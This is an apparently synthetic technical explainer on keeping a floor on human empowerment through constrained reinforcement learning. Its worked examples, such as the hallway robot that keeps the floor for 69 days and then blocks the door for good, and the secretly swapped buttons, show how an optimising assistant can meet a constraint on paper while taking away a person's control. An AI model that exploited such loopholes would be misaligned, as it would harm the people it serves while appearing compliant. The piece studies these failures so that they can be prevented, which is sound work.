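# Enforcing a minimum on human empowerment with constrained reinforcement learning

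## What is a floor on a person's empowerment?

A floor on a person's empowerment is the minimum control over what happens next that an artificial assistant, such as a household robot or a program that edits code, must leave to the person it serves. The assistant earns a score for doing its task well, and some ways of doing the task well leave the person with less control. For example, a robot can store boxes so efficiently that the owner of the house can no longer get to the back door. The assistant must keep the person's control at or above the floor even when going below it would earn a higher score. Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can affect the future. The methods for enforcing the floor come from constrained reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to raise one quantity while keeping others within limits.

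### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Its usual model of the world is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The system also receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The system learns by adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time.

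Rewards that lie far off usually count for less. Designers multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the system tries to maximise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

A reward of 1 every day forever is worth a total of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The discount factor therefore determines how much weight later rewards get.

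When a person and the system act in the same environment, the next state depends on what both of them do. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) therefore give the human and the robot separate action sets and policies within one MDP. A designer can adjust only the robot's policy and has to predict the person's actions from observation or from a model.

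Training is the period when the learning algorithm is still changing the policy, often in a simulator, and it involves trying actions that turn out badly. Deployment is the period when the policy acts for a real person, usually without further change. A method can keep the floor in deployment after breaking it throughout training. This is harmless when the robot walls in a simulated resident, but a robot that learns in an occupied house could harm someone. A policy that kept the floor in the simulator can also break it in a house that differs from the simulated one.

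### Counting control in bits

Information theory starts from entropy, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment: An Introduction*, describe as the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. For an outcome $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$ it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely places have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions single out one of eight. The mutual information between a person's action $A$ and a later state $S'$ is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

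$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A).$$

This number is large only when many futures are possible and the person's action largely determines which one happens. If the doors in a house open and shut at random, many futures are possible for the person inside, but knowing what they did does little to help predict which one happens.

Mutual information also depends on how often the person picks each action. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), removed that dependence by taking the largest value that any way of picking could give:

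$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid S=s).$$

Engineers call this maximum channel capacity, the highest rate at which a noisy line can reliably carry messages. Here the person's action is the message sent and the future state is the message received, so empowerment is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about the future state.

Suppose a person can walk at will to any of eight places in a house by tomorrow evening. If they pick each place with probability one eighth, $H(S') = 3$ bits. Their choice determines where they end up, so $H(S'\mid A) = 0$, and the mutual information is 3 bits. No other way of picking among the eight places gives more. As *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains, empowerment without noise is the logarithm of the number of different results that the available actions can produce. Eight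 buttons that each open one of the same two doors therefore give 1 bit, because there are only two different results.

Noise lowers the capacity gradually. Suppose a person picks one of two doors but ends up behind the other one time in ten. Both places remain reachable, so counting them would show no loss, but the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 because the choice no longer fully determines the outcome.

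The number also depends on how far ahead one looks. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) calls the time horizon the central free parameter of the calculation and gives the example of laws that restrict freedom now to limit damage later. A calculation over a short period would count only the restriction. A floor of "2 bits" is therefore incomplete without a stated period. Empowerment is harder to compute over longer periods because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible actions per step, there are 100,000 possible five-step sequences.

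### Control in use, and control over goals

Empowerment describes what a person could do. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that it depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions, not on how the person behaves. The assistant's behaviour does affect it, because the assistant is part of the person's environment. Effective empowerment measures the information that a person's actions carry about the future given how they actually behave, without maximising over possible behaviours.

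*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between empowerment and effective empowerment with a mountain. A hiker who stays at the summit has high empowerment because there are many trails to choose from, but effective empowerment requires actually taking different trails. In the house with eight reachable places, a resident who goes to the kitchen every day has an empowerment of 3 bits and an effective empowerment of zero. If the resident instead spends half of their days in the kitchen and divides the rest evenly among the other seven places, effective empowerment rises to about 2.4 bits and empowerment stays at 3.

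Myers and colleagues prefer effective empowerment because an algorithm can estimate it from what people actually do, whereas computing empowerment requires knowledge of behaviour that nobody has displayed. Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment over the same channel and horizon, because a person's real behaviour is one of the candidates in the maximisation. So an assistant that keeps effective empowerment above 2 bits also keeps empowerment above 2 bits. The converse fails because a person who has many options but happily follows a routine can have high empowerment and low effective empowerment. Such a person could fall below a floor on effective empowerment, and the assistant could raise them above it only by getting them to behave less predictably. A floor on empowerment avoids this problem because it depends on what the person could do.

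Neither quantity mentions what the person might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a measure of power that does. They begin with a set of possible goals, each of them a condition that the world might satisfy, and ask of each goal $g$ how likely the person would be to reach it if they were trying. Call this capability $C_g(s)$. It equals 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it equals a discount factor times the expected capability at the next step, and it drops to zero if the process ends with the goal unmet. The person's power in state $s$ is then

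$$\text{Power}(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta > 1.$$

The assistant does not need a belief about which goal the person holds. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, including that an unreachable goal adds nothing and that the bits of two independent situations add up. They suggest $\zeta = 2$. A person who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits, the same as with empowerment.

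The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. Channel capacity is 1 bit both for a choice between two certain outcomes and for a choice between two coin tosses, where one coin yields A or B and the other yields C or D. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, the goal-based measure gives 1 bit for the certain outcomes but 0 for the coin tosses, because four goals with a capability of one half each contribute a total of $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, whose logarithm is 0. A person who wants A in particular would probably agree that the coin tosses leave them less empowered.

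The other addition is bounded rationality. Channel capacity assumes a person can use every option without error. Heitzig and Potham add a model of how people actually choose, for instance one in which people are more likely to choose better options but still make mistakes. Suppose a person is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. On a menu of eight, they pick correctly 56 per cent of the time, and with $\zeta = 2$ their power is about 1.3 bits. On a menu of 64, they pick correctly one time in eight and their power falls to 0 bits, although channel capacity rises from 3 bits to 6. Heitzig and Potham (2025) combined this kind of noisy choice with habit in an earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*.

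This approach requires someone to supply the list of goals and the model of the person, and either can be wrong. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that the list invites distortion and manipulation. For example, a goal weighs more if the designer splits it into twenty variants than if it is listed once. Channel capacity needs no list of goals, which is much of its appeal.

### Maximise it, or hold a minimum

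A designer who can measure empowerment can put it to work in two ways. One is to make it the objective, so that the assistant seeks the policy $\pi$ with the largest

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathcal{E}(s_t)\Big].$$

Klyubin and colleagues considered an agent that looks after its own empowerment. Salge and Polani applied the idea to the agent's human partner. In one of their simulations, a laser beam stops a person from passing but cannot hurt the robot. The person has the most empowerment when the robot's body blocks the beam, so the robot needs no specific rule about lasers. Later work applied the approach to language models, including the coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and Tuyls, 2025).

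The alternative is to keep the task reward as the objective and to impose a floor $c$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{E}(s_t)\ge c.$$

Heitzig and Potham briefly mention a design of this kind, in which an assistant could optimise some other quantity on condition that long-term human power does not decrease, or does not fall below its starting level. They add that this problem may have no solution, and they instead analyse an assistant that maximises human power.

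The main reason to prefer a floor is that a maximiser keeps adding options after the person has any use for them. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot maximising channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible, which in the menu example means 64 rather than eight. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give a starker example in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can either help with the goals or block them and hand over a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. With the robot's help, they can reach one of four goals at one of three moments, or none at all, which makes 13 histories,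 or about 3.7 bits. The maximiser therefore hands over the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that a person pursuing one of $N$ goals needs at most $\log_2 N$ bits of the channel, which here is 2. An assistant under a 2-bit floor already meets it at 3.7 bits, so it gains nothing by going to 9 and can get on with its task.

However, the floor does not fix the measure itself. The useless switchboard exceeds a 2-bit floor by 7 bits, so if blocking the person's goals helped an assistant with its task, it could block them, hand over the switches, and still meet the floor. The floor does remove the incentive to do this only to gain bits.

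Ji and colleagues give some reason to think that a minimum number of bits is worth having. They prove that, in worlds with finitely many states, the ability of a person (or any agent) to adapt to a reward revealed later is at least proportional to the number of bits, provided the reward is drawn without favouring any states over others. Under that condition, guaranteeing a minimum number of bits also guarantees a minimum ability to adapt. The guarantee no longer holds when some states matter more than others, as they do to real people.

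Maximising empowerment also has an advantage over enforcing a floor. A maximiser gains nothing by trading the person's control for task reward, whereas an assistant under a floor benefits from reducing that control as far as the minimum, $c$, whenever that raises task reward. Choosing $c$ therefore means deciding how much control a person may lose, and the mathematics can't settle that decision.

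### The robot in the hallway

A small example lets us compare the enforcement methods on the same numbers. Each day a household robot either keeps the hallway clear or stacks boxes in it. Stacking gets more of the robot's work done and so earns more reward, but cuts the person off from most of the house. The empowerment horizon is one day, there is no noise, and in the simplest version nothing carries over from one day to the next.

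| Robot's action for the day | Reward | Places the person can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hallway clear | 1 | 8 | 3 bits |
| Stack boxes in the hallway | 3 | 2 | 1 bit |

The floor is $c = 2$ bits, equivalent to four places that the person can reach at will. If each place counts as one possible goal and the person makes no mistakes, the measure of Heitzig and Potham gives the same figures without discounting, so the example does not depend on which of the two measures is used. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would keep the hallway clear every day, while one that maximised reward with no floor would stack boxes there every day. The person's empowerment is 1 bit above the floor when the hallway is clear and 1 bit below it when the hallway is blocked. Since a policy assigns probabilities to actions, the robot can also choose between the two at random. Its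 whole policy is then a single number $p$, the probability of stacking on a given day.

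## How is a floor written as a constraint, and what does an average floor allow?

Because the state $s_t$ depends on chance, a designer has to decide whether the floor on the person's empowerment, $\mathcal{E}(s_t)\ge c$, must hold in every state that occurs or only on average. Most constrained reinforcement learning uses averages because they fit the standard mathematics of MDPs. Under an average floor of 2 bits, the hallway robot may leave the resident with 1 bit on half of all days, or on every day after the first ten weeks, as long as empowerment on the other days is high enough to keep the average at 2 bits.

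### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a sequential decision problem that maximises expected reward subject to limits on other expected totals. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, write these limits as floors. Alongside the main reward there are auxiliary signals, and the discounted total of each signal must reach a threshold. With the person's empowerment as the only auxiliary signal, the problem is

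$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathcal{E}(s_t)\Big]\ \ge\ c.$$

Multiplying the discounted total by $1-\gamma$ turns it into a weighted average, because the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1. A person who has 2 bits every day therefore scores 2, whereas the discounted total at $\gamma=0.99$ would be 200.

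Suppose for now that empowerment depends only on the current state. It is 3 bits when the hallway is clear and 1 bit when it is blocked, whatever the robot does tomorrow. The robot acts in the morning, and that day's empowerment depends on whether it leaves the hallway clear or blocked.

A policy is feasible if it meets the floor, and a floor is feasible if at least one policy meets it. To check a single floor, the designer ignores the task reward, finds the policy with the highest discounted empowerment and compares that value with $c$. In the hallway, the highest value is 3 bits, so a floor of 2 is feasible.

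### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

Searching over policies directly is awkward, because a change in what the robot does today also changes the states it meets tomorrow. The usual way round this is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t\,\Pr(\text{state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ at step } t\mid\pi).$$

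These shares add up to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that stacks boxes on the first day and keeps the hallway clear every day after that has a share of 0.01 for stacking and 0.99 for keeping the hallway clear.

The normalised reward is then just $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and the normalised empowerment is $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a)$, where $e(s,a)$ is the person's empowerment on a day when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Both are linear in $\mu$, so the whole problem becomes a linear programme:

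$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\mu\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a\mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s,\\ & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a)\ \ge\ c.\end{aligned}$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The equation for each state, which Ko and colleagues call the Bellman flow constraint, requires the share of time in that state to equal the share from starting there plus the discounted share that flows in from other states. Only shares that some policy could produce satisfy it. After solving the programme, the designer recovers the policy as $\pi(a\mid s)=\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$.

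This recipe yields only memoryless policies, which choose actions using the current state and ignore the past. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that every policy, including one that remembers its entire history, has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. Dividing the original policy's occupancy measure as above gives that memoryless policy. The occupancy measures of both policies satisfy the same flow equations, which have only one solution for a given memoryless policy, so the two measures are equal. The memoryless policy therefore earns the same discounted reward and leaves the person the same discounted empowerment.

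In the hallway nothing carries over from day to day, so there is a single decision state and the flow equation only requires that the two shares add up to 1. If $x$ is the share for stacking, the programme is

$$\max_{0\le x\le 1}\ 3x + (1-x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+3(1-x)\ge 2.$$

The reward is $1+2x$ and the empowerment is $3-2x$, so the floor allows $x$ up to one half. The best policy tosses a fair coin every morning and stacks boxes if it comes up heads. It earns an average reward of 2 and leaves the person an average of 2 bits. The person never has 2 bits on any single day, because they have 3 bits on half of the days and 1 bit on the other half.

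Reward and bits of empowerment add up to 4 every day, so raising average empowerment by one bit lowers average reward by one unit. Lagrangian training searches for this rate, which is the multiplier.

### How much randomness the best policy needs

Without the coin, a memoryless robot has only two policies. It can keep the hallway clear every day, for a reward of 1, or stack every day and violate the floor. Randomising therefore doubles the reward. In ordinary MDPs, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

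However, the best policy needs very little randomness. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the standard textbook, first published in 1999, covers the general result that with one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. A linear programme always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be non-negative. Here the constraints are one flow equation per state, plus the floor. Every state the robot visits needs at least one non-zero variable, for the action the robot takes there, so at most one variable is left for a second action in one of those states. In a house with a thousand states, the robot can therefore follow a fixed rule in 999 of them and choose randomly between two actions in the other. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the result to infinitely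 many states and to $M$ constraints, for which $M$ extra actions are enough.

Even one random choice may be hard to justify to the people affected. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website where dice determine what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability and explanation. A resident who cannot get to the back door today could reasonably object if the only reason is a coin flip. Restricting the robot to deterministic memoryless policies would avoid this, but the same post proves that checking whether any such policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. The proof uses only two constraints, so the result applies even to a problem with just a floor and a target for the reward.

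A policy with memory is better than flipping a coin. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that for a single constraint on a long-run average, a round-robin policy, which cycles through actions in a fixed order, is also optimal, provided every deterministic policy eventually settles into one connected set of states. In the hallway, this means stacking on alternate days. The averages are the same as with the coin, but the resident knows a day ahead when the back door will be accessible. With $\gamma=0.99$, the order matters slightly. Starting with a clear day gives a discounted average of 2.005 bits, while starting with a blocked day gives 1.995, just below the floor.

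### What discounting allows

Discounting gives more weight to early days, and a robot can use this to meet the floor early and then stop. Suppose it keeps the hallway clear for $n$ days and stacks boxes on every day after that. The first $n$ days carry a total weight of $1-\gamma^n$, so the normalised empowerment is

$$3(1-\gamma^n)+1\cdot\gamma^n = 3-2\gamma^n,$$

which reaches 2 as soon as $\gamma^n\le\tfrac12$. For $\gamma=0.99$ the smallest such $n$ is 69. Sixty-nine days at 3 bits satisfy a floor of 2 bits even if the person has 1 bit on every later day of their life.

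A discount factor closer to 1 only delays when the robot can block the hallway. The robot has to keep it clear for a week with $\gamma=0.9$ and for 693 days with $\gamma=0.999$.

Suppose the robot keeps the hallway clear for 68 days, stacks boxes on the 69th with a probability of about 3 per cent, and stacks them every day from then on. The discounted share of stacking is then exactly one half, so the occupancy measure, the reward and the discounted empowerment are the same as for the daily coin toss. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer the coin toss. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that whenever the problem is feasible, there is an optimal policy that stops randomising and follows a fixed rule from some step onward. It presents the limited randomisation as an attractive property, which it is for many engineering problems, but in the hallway the fixed rule is to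 stack boxes for ever.

A robot that does the reverse, blocking the hallway for the first 68 days and then keeping it clear for good, also passes, with a discounted average of 2.01 bits. A floor of 2 bits on the discounted average therefore allows empowerment in the distant future to be either 1 bit or 3 bits.

It might seem that a designer could avoid the problem by using only memoryless policies, which cannot count days. That works in the simple hallway but fails when actions are irreversible. Suppose the boxes are so heavy that once the robot has stacked them nobody can move them again, and that the robot goes on earning 3 a day afterwards. The only choice is then the probability $q$ of stacking on a day when the hallway is still clear, and the normalised empowerment equals 2 bits when

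$$\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-q)}{1-\gamma(1-q)}=\frac12,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q=1-\frac{1}{2-\gamma}\approx 0.0099.$$

The linear programme yields this policy. Each morning the robot walls off the back of the house with a probability of about 1 per cent. Half of residents lose access within 70 days, about 3 per cent still have it after a year, and everyone eventually loses it. The policy randomises in one state, as the theory requires, and meets the floor exactly.

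The constraint applies only once, from the starting state. Someone who recalculated the discounted average from day 70 of the 69-day schedule would get 1 bit, which clearly breaches the floor. But the original constraint includes the 69 good days already past, so it requires an average of only about 1 bit from then on. The designer can prevent this by imposing the discounted floor again from every state the robot might reach. The robot with the heavy boxes could then never stack them, because the average from the blocked state is 1 bit forever. Tossing a coin every morning would still be allowed in the simple hallway.

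### Averages over luck and over people

A CMDP constraint averages over possible futures as well as summing over time, so good outcomes in one future can offset bad ones in another. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) illustrates this with a lottery in which a constraint limits the expected share of time a person spends broke to 0.3. If the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the optimal policy after a win is to squander all the money, because winning is so rare that going broke afterwards hardly affects the average.

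An average floor on empowerment gives the weakest protection to people in unusual situations. Suppose one resident in a hundred breaks a leg, and probably depends on the robot more than anyone else does. If the robot's policy leaves that resident with no options (0 bits of empowerment) while everyone else has 3 bits, the average is still 2.97 bits, far above the floor.

A limit on an average can also restrict an agent because of bad luck that did not happen. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Moshe Haviv in which a process has an even chance of entering a region where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. In the other branch, the agent can choose a high-reward option that leads to bad states 10 per cent of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 per cent. Choosing the option would bring it to 15 per cent, the average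 of 20 and 10, so the agent must decline. If the process had started in that branch, the option would have been allowed, because 10 per cent is within the limit.

The constraint also averages over the starting distribution $d_0$, and therefore over the people served. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two starting states. From the left state, the rewarding action lowers the constrained quantity by 1, while any start in the right state raises it by 1, and the total must not be negative. The policy can never take the rewarding action if every start is on the left, but it can take it every time if half of the starts are on the right. Similarly, a robot company could meet an average floor by relying on customers with large, accessible houses to make up for customers without them.

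There is evidence of this compensation in language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) started from a model whose average harmfulness score was already below the permitted limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, since it already satisfied the constraint. Peng and colleagues then replaced each response's cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so that a very safe response could no longer offset an unsafe one, and the number of unsafe responses fell.

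The same change works for a floor on empowerment. The designer requires the expected shortfall, $\mathbb{E}[\max(c-\mathcal{E}(s_t),0)]$, to be zero at every step, instead of constraining the average number of bits. In the hallway, the daily coin toss has an expected shortfall of half a bit, and only a permanently clear hallway has none. So a CMDP can enforce a strict floor through an average, provided the averaged quantity doesn't count surpluses. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point about chance constraints, which limit the probability of ever leaving a safe set: a suitably chosen cost can make a cumulative constraint imply a chance constraint, although the two are not equivalent.

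Some guarantees average over training episodes too. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that an algorithm can have zero violation under the usual measure for learning while breaking the constraint in every second episode. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require the constraint to hold in every training episode, but it limits only the episode's expected cost, so an individual run can exceed the limit.

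### What the floor can apply to

The table compares five versions of a 2-bit floor in the simple hallway, where the robot can clear the boxes away again. In the last row, the robot leaves after a 30-day job.

| Floor applies to | Requirement | Best average reward | What the person can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted total | $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\mathcal{E}(s_t)\ge c$ | 2 | A weighted average of 2 bits, calculated on the first day and dominated by the early period |
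| Long-run average | $\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t<T}\mathcal{E}(s_t)\ge c$ | 2 | An expected average of 2 bits over an unlimited future, and nothing for any particular year |
| Each day's expectation | $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(s_t)]\ge c$ for every $t$ | 2 | An expected 2 bits on every date, as calculated at the start |
| Each state reached | $\mathcal{E}(s_t)\ge c$ for every $t$, with certainty | 1 | At least 2 bits every day |
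| End of the episode | $\mathcal{E}(s_T)\ge c$, with certainty | 2.93 | At least 2 bits when the robot leaves |

A floor on the long-run average rules out the 69-day schedule, whose average falls to 1 bit. But the average gives no weight to any finite period, so ten years with a blocked hallway would not violate the floor if the robot behaved well enough afterwards. The floor also does not protect each individual. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) study policies that choose one deterministic rule at random at the start and follow it permanently, and they note that an optimal mixture needs at most two rules. In the hallway example, the robot would choose its rule by a coin toss on delivery. Half of the customers would have a clear hallway for life and half a blocked one, with an average of exactly 2 bits. This policy also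 satisfies a floor on each day's expected empowerment, which is always 2 bits.

With a floor on the final state, the robot can block the hallway for 29 days and clear it on the last. That earns 88 units of reward, compared with 30 for keeping the hallway clear throughout, and the person's average empowerment over the month is about 1.07 bits. This arrangement is sensible for some jobs. People who hire movers, for example, expect to climb over boxes for a day and want the house back afterwards. It suits an assistant that stays indefinitely much less well, because there is no last day on which the floor applies.

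Only a floor on each state gives the person 2 bits every day, and in the hallway it halves the reward that an average floor allows. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same trade-off in general terms, saying that constraints that must hold with certainty usually give more safety and less reward than constraints on expected values. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, which covers the control of chemical plants, consider constraints on expected values typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

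A brief drop in a person's options is less serious than excess pressure in a reactor, where a single breach can be fatal. Many residents would accept a blocked hallway every other day in return for a robot that gets twice as much done. They would not accept losing the back door permanently, or having their loss offset by another customer's gain, and an average floor permits both. This is a good argument for a floor on each state, perhaps with a lower $c$ or with empowerment measured over a longer period, so that brief, reversible losses do not count as breaches.

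A floor on each state is also the kind most easily made impossible to satisfy. In Haviv's example, no policy can satisfy the limit with certainty, because the process enters the bad region half of the time whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only the consequences of decisions that the agent controls. If an illness leaves the resident with 1 bit for a week whatever the robot does, no policy can meet a strict 2-bit floor, and the CMDP by itself does not specify what the robot should do then.

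## What changes when a person's options depend on the assistant's own policy?

The linear programme needs a fixed number of bits for each state and action. The hallway example met this requirement because the person's empowerment was 3 bits or 1 bit whatever the robot did afterwards. But in most settings, what a person can achieve over a day depends on what the assistant does during that day. Suppose two residents go to bed in identical houses, each with a clear hallway. One robot will leave the hallway alone the next morning, and the other will fill it with boxes before breakfast. Only the first resident can plan to use the back door, even though both houses are in the same state overnight.

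Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study assistants that help one person and take options away from a bystander. Their definition therefore includes the assistant's policy $\pi_A$:

$$E^H(s;\pi_A)=I(A_{0:H-1};S_H\mid S_0=s).$$

Here $A_{0:H-1}$ is a person's next $H$ actions and $S_H$ is the state that follows them. The probabilities depend on everyone's behaviour in the environment, including the assistant's. Since the person's own behaviour is fixed too, this quantity is effective empowerment. The corresponding empowerment is $\mathcal{E}(s;\pi_A)$. In *AvE* (2020), by contrast, the environment alone is the channel from a person's actions to their results.

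The hallway shows how much the assistant's policy can matter. Suppose the resident has to decide in the evening where to go the next day, and the robot tosses its coin in the morning. If the robot blocks the hallway, a resident bound for one of the six places behind the boxes ends up in the kitchen, one of the two places that always stay accessible. For any stacking probability $p$ above about 0.27, the resident's empowerment works out as

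$$\mathcal{E}(p)=\log_2\big(1+6^{\,1-p}\big).$$

At $p=\tfrac12$ this is 1.79 bits, which is 0.21 bits less than the 2 bits a resident would average if they could look at the hallway before deciding. The coin toss that met the average floor therefore falls below it when the resident can't look first. To leave the resident 2 bits, the robot can stack on at most 38.7 per cent of days, which lowers its average reward from 2 to 1.77.

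In the linear programme, the floor was a sum of unknown shares $\mu(s,a)$ multiplied by known numbers $e(s,a)$. It now becomes

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\mathcal{E}(s;\pi_\mu)\ \ge\ c,$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time in state $s$ and $\pi_\mu$ is the policy that the designer recovers from $\mu$. The unknown shares appear inside $\mathcal{E}$ as well as in front of it, so the constraint is no longer linear. A floor on every state changes too. It used to amount to a list of forbidden states, but now the same state can be acceptable under one policy and unacceptable under another.

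### Secret mixtures and the swapped buttons

A nonlinear constraint is often manageable if the set of policies it allows is convex, meaning that every mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. The set allowed by a floor on empowerment is not always convex. This follows from a short derivation using standard information theory rather than from a published theorem about assistants.

Suppose the assistant tosses a coin $Z$ in secret, follows one policy with probability $\theta$ and another with probability $1-\theta$, and the person chooses an action $A$ without knowing the result. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the mutual information between the person's action and the outcome under each policy separately. Then

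$$I(A;S')\ \le\ I(A;S',Z)\ =\ I(A;S'\mid Z)\ =\ \theta I_1+(1-\theta)I_2.$$

The inequality holds because ignoring the coin cannot add information, and the first equality holds because the person's action is independent of the coin. For any fixed way of choosing actions, mutual information is therefore a convex function of the channel: a mixture never has more than the average of its parts. Capacity is the largest of these functions at each point, and the largest of several convex functions is also convex, so

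$$\mathcal{E}(\text{mixture})\ \le\ \theta\,\mathcal{E}_1+(1-\theta)\,\mathcal{E}_2.$$

This inequality would help enforce a maximum on empowerment, because if two policies each leave the person with at most 2 bits, so does any secret mixture of them. It does not guarantee that a mixture will meet a minimum that both policies meet.

Two policies can each meet a floor on empowerment while a random mixture of them does not. Under policy A, the person's left button opens the left door and the right button opens the right door. Under policy B, the assistant has swapped the wires. Each policy gives the person 1 bit of empowerment, because each button reliably opens a different door. If the assistant secretly chooses between A and B with a fair coin before each press, either button opens either door half of the time, and the person has 0 bits. Both doors still open as often as before, so a measure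 that only checked which doors can open would show no loss. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism of measures based on reachability, which can miss a loss of influence when the states remain accessible.

Telling the person the result of the coin toss restores the full bit, because the result is then part of the state in which the person acts. How often the assistant tosses the coin also matters. The table gives the person's empowerment over one press and over ten presses when a display records which doors have opened.

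| How the assistant sets the wiring | One press | Ten presses |
|---|---|---|
| Always straight, or always swapped | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| New coin before each press, kept secret | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One coin at the start, kept secret | 0 bits | 9 bits |
| One coin at the start, announced | 1 bit | 10 bits |

When one secret coin decides the wiring, a sequence of presses under straight wiring produces the same record as the opposite sequence under swapped wiring. The person can therefore choose reliably among 512 pairs of sequences instead of 1,024 single sequences, which lowers their empowerment by one bit. The person learns the wiring from the first press and has full control from then on.

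The two secret coins also show that an occupancy measure doesn't determine how much control the person has. If the person presses both buttons equally often, flipping one coin at the start produces the same occupancy measure as flipping a new coin before each press, because the wiring is straight half of the time for every display. Yet over ten presses the person has 9 bits with the single coin and 0 bits with the new coins. A programme written purely in terms of $\mu$ therefore cannot distinguish the two policies. Replacing a policy with the memoryless one that has the same occupancy measure keeps the expected reward but can destroy the person's control.

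Non-convexity makes learning harder even for memoryless policies. Let $q$ be the probability that the assistant secretly swaps the wires before a press. The person's empowerment is $1-h(q)$, where $h(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability $q$. A floor of half a bit allows only $q$ below about 0.11 or above about 0.89. Suppose straight wiring earns a reward of 1 and swapped wiring earns 3. An algorithm that starts with straight wiring and takes small steps without breaking the floor gets stuck at $q=0.11$, for a reward of 1.22. Always swapping earns 3 and leaves the person a full bit, but the algorithm could reach it only by passing through policies that leave the person almost no empowerment. Averaging policies that each meet the floor can also produce one that breaks it, which matters for Lagrangian training because many of its guarantees apply only to an average.

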